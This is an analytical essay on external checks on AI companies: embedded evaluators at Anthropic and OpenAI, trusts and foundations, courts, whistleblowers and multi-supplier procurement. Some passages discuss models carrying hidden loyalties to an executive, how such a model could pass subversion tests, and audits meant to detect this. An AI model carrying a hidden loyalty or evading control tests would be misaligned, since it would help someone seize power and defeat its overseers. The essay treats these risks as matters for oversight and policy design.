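An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with close to an employee's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started getting this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

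Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture has trained thousands of its staff to sell services based on Claude. Anthropic has disclosed this conflict of interest but hasn't removed it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

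Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of privileged access starting in early December. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of the Gujarat experiment and of METR's latest assessment at Anthropic, which ran from August to October.

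| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who paid | A central pool | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce, with free computing from OpenAI |
| Who decided on access | Audit rules | Anthropic could refuse requests | OpenAI can refuse requests |
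| What the company could keep from the public | Not the company's decision | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR refused payment, which removes one reason to please Anthropic, but it still needs the company's permission to conduct another review.

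Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

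NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. This delay is sensible if criminals could exploit the problem, but it also lets OpenAI announce a finding and its solution together.

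### What the evaluators have found and what they don't look for

Outside reviewers can find gaps in a developer's evidence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic show. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It relied partly on a staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish it.

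In its public report for August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version and considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

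Both errors made the danger look smaller or better understood than it was, and the August wording kept Anthropic below its own threshold. This fits self-serving bias, but two cases can't establish a pattern. The public statement in August was also firmer than the private one, which suggests selective reporting. 1.97 is less than 2, but the calculation is so uncertain that the difference means very little. METR said it would not have been surprised by an October rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

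Without METR, the public would not have known about the private doubts. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. A second reviewer with different sympathies could check the full evidence without publishing it, much as independent agencies rechecked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

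The terms have improved, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a lighter review, under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers may write more cautiously when they know a company can suppress their work.

None of these projects is about power concentration. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covered misalignment in AI agents that the companies use internally. At OpenAI, METR will examine misaligned behavior in the company's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce will review tests for deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about whether models try to subvert the mechanisms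 that align and control them. If a chief executive secretly ordered staff to give a model a personal loyalty, the model might pass a test for such subversion, because it would be obeying the people who control it.

Some of the work still bears on concentrated power. METR's estimates of acceleration partly measure how much a company still depends on its staff. Evaluators who search training data for misalignment might also find a planted loyalty. But nobody has asked the evaluators to report how many people can use an unrestricted model, or whether a chief executive can get an exemption from the rules.

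### Whether evaluators need a regulator's penalties

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can restrain anyone. Dario Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Karpf thinks the voluntary version is closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed. He also predicts that many evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. He would instead make companies liable for the harm their products do.

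The comparison with Andersen fits Accenture better than METR. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, while METR took no payment from Anthropic and publicly criticized it. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may ease Karpf's worry about jobs. But METR has never had to tell Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, and no one knows whether it would keep its access if it did.

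In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. Applying those rules strictly to AI would leave few qualified evaluators, which is the trade-off between impartiality and expertise that Vermeule describes.

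Publicity is a penalty, since investors, customers and legislators read METR's reports, but the regulator in Gujarat could shut the plants down. More truthful audits might have had little effect on pollution if nobody had been able to act on them.

### Trustees and foundations

A check can also come from a company's own structure. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023 for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. This could protect directors who vote against the shareholders' interests. But Anthropic chose the first trustees, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That provision guards against trustees whose judgment fails, though it also lets shareholders remove a restraint on themselves.

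The trust acts through the directors it elects. It can't inspect a model or stop a training run itself, and directors usually learn about the company from its managers. A trustee who wanted to know whether the chief executive had too much control would benefit from direct contact with METR.

OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to providing one. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model. Transluce will give this committee its complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version, and can bring it disputes over access. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they may be reviewing decisions they helped make.

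Legal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had explained their decision badly, and the employees may have been right to oppose it. But many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because they were waiting to sell shares at a high price.

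Some rivals offer even less protection. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, and Google's two founders together can do the same at Alphabet, its parent company.

### Courts, legislatures and whistleblowers

Courts can stop a company or a president without either one's permission. But they have to wait for somebody to sue, and they rule on whether a decision is lawful, not whether it is safe. They can also be slow. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a label in February 2026 and was still going on in November, after two courts had reached different results and Anthropic had released several new models.

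Legislatures include people who would lose if the executive gained too much power, and they can pass laws, call witnesses and withhold money. To use these powers well, they need information, some of which comes from inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from inside. One did so after the FBI's dispute with Apple. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A government's internal reviewers can therefore be as dependent on its leader as METR is on Anthropic.

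Whistleblowers may notice an abuse of power before any of these bodies do. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protection mainly covers staff who handle safety incidents, but the person who notices an executive's secret access to a model may work on computer infrastructure. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't clearly include someone using an obedient model to take over. Ordinary labor law protects people who report crimes, but someone can gather a great deal of power without committing one.

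A company's contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo under the 2026 pilot, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects trade secrets, but an employee who suspected their own managers would be unwise to contact Apollo this way.

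Leaks can also do harm. When many employees are each able to leak a dangerous method, the one who most underrates the harm may release it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A confidential outside office that could investigate complaints without publishing them would reduce this risk. But as AI replaces staff, there will be fewer people to notice problems.

### Limits on the systems themselves

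Outside review may come too late if a leader already commands loyal machines. Forethought's report on coups therefore recommends limits on how people build, use and buy advanced AI. Companies and governments would publish rules of use under which AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power, including the head of the organization that runs them. They would enforce the rules with strong security, records of how senior people use the systems, and audits for hidden loyalties. Audits should also check for exemptions, because an executive who can switch off a rule can misuse the systems even if they have no hidden loyalties.

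The report also favors sharing capable AI among people who can check one another. A legislature with a model as good as the executive's could examine a military contract or detect an attempt to bypass a court. Shared access makes theft and misuse somewhat more likely, so the models might stay in secure buildings, with each institution able to use them but not copy the weights.

For armies, Forethought recommends more than one AI supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 3% chance of hiding a loyalty in its systems, independently of the others. An army that buys everything from one supplier has a 3% chance that its whole AI force is loyal to someone else. If it buys a third from each of three suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to

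$$1 - 0.97^3 \approx 8.7\%,$$

but the chance that two or more are compromised is only about 0.26%. A plotter would then probably control a third of the force and face opposition from the rest.

This helps only if the other systems oppose the plotter. If they stay passive, controlling a third may be enough, as military coups have shown. The suppliers would also have to be separate, because three companies that adapt the same open-weight model could all inherit the same loyalty. And if all three systems obey the head of state without question, buying from several companies does nothing to prevent an executive coup.

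### Supervising talks between companies

Companies that want to slow down together would also have a stake in what they decide, because the same meeting could settle both safety rules and market shares. The US Defense Production Act offers a model for such meetings. It gives companies that cooperate in an emergency some protection from antitrust claims if the government approves a written agreement. A federal official has to attend their meetings, the companies keep a full transcript, and competition authorities monitor the results. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic.

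An agreement on AI could follow similar rules with a narrower purpose. Companies might share warning signs of misalignment and agree on when to pause training, but not discuss prices, customers or hiring. The protection could expire after a year unless the authorities renewed it, and smaller developers could see the terms and object. Officials at the talks might have interests too, such as a pace that suited their own military, so opposition legislators or outside technical experts could read the transcript, with only dangerous details removed. This review would slow the talks a little, but much less than a lawsuit would.

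### When outside reviewers bring their own bias

In 1976, critics of the Central Intelligence Agency thought its analysts were underestimating the Soviet threat. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence. The best known of these Team B panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. The organizers chose members who already had a more pessimistic view of the Soviet Union than the agency did.

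Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by early 1984, but they had about 235. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting American submarines, it suggested that one might have been deployed without anyone noticing. The panel fairly criticized analysts for assuming too readily that Soviet planners thought like Americans. But a Senate committee criticized the panel's one-sided membership in 1978, and an internal review in 1989 found that even the agency's estimates since the mid-1970s had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernize.

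If outsiders still disagree after seeing the insiders' evidence, either side may be biased. Team B had access and expertise but also a slant, so its dissent didn't prove that the insiders were biased.

Evaluators of AI companies have incentives both to find danger and to go easy on the company. Finding a danger shows donors and legislators that their work matters, but staying on good terms with a company helps them get access again. Transluce, for example, expects its pilot to lead to a larger program. Civil liberties groups, rival companies and people who fear extinction have their own biases. A review panel could include several of these people and have them write separate estimates before they meet. Choosing them at random would stop a company from picking sympathetic reviewers, but the list of candidates has to be broad. If almost everyone on it comes from the same small community as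 the company's safety staff, the panel will share that community's assumptions.

### Comparing the checks

The ratings in the table are rough, and particular institutions will do better or worse than their ratings. The ratings for a regulator apply only if a legislature has created one with inspectors inside AI companies.

| Check | Independence | Information | Expertise | Speed | Power to stop a decision |
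|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate | High, within their scope | High | Weeks to months | None |
| Company trust or foundation | Moderate | Mostly from managers | Varies | Days | High on paper |
| Regulator with inspectors | High toward companies, low toward its own government | High | Moderate | Days to months | High |
| Court | High | Only what the parties present | Low on AI | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months | High |
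| Legislature | Mixed | Low without inspectors | Low to moderate | Months to years | High |
| Whistleblower | Varies | High on one part | Often high | Immediate | None directly |
| Rival AI suppliers | Low | High on their own systems | High | Immediate | Only if they refuse to cooperate |

Evaluators have information but no power to act on it, so they would work better together with courts, which have power but little information. A law could let an evaluator who finds a serious danger trigger a short pause. A court or regulator would then have 30 days to confirm the pause or let it lapse. The evaluator would need only enough authority to prevent an irreversible step while the court or regulator considered the evidence.

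How many reviewers should have to agree to block a decision depends on the decision. Suppose each of three reviewers catches a dangerous decision half the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If any one of them can block it, they will stop 87.5% of dangerous decisions but also 27% of safe ones. If two have to agree, they will stop only half of the dangerous decisions, but fewer than 3% of the safe ones. It therefore makes sense to let any one reviewer impose a short pause before a step that nobody could undo, such as giving one executive sole command of a military AI system. A permanent ban should need wider agreement. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all three rely on the same redacted report, they will tend to miss the same dangers.
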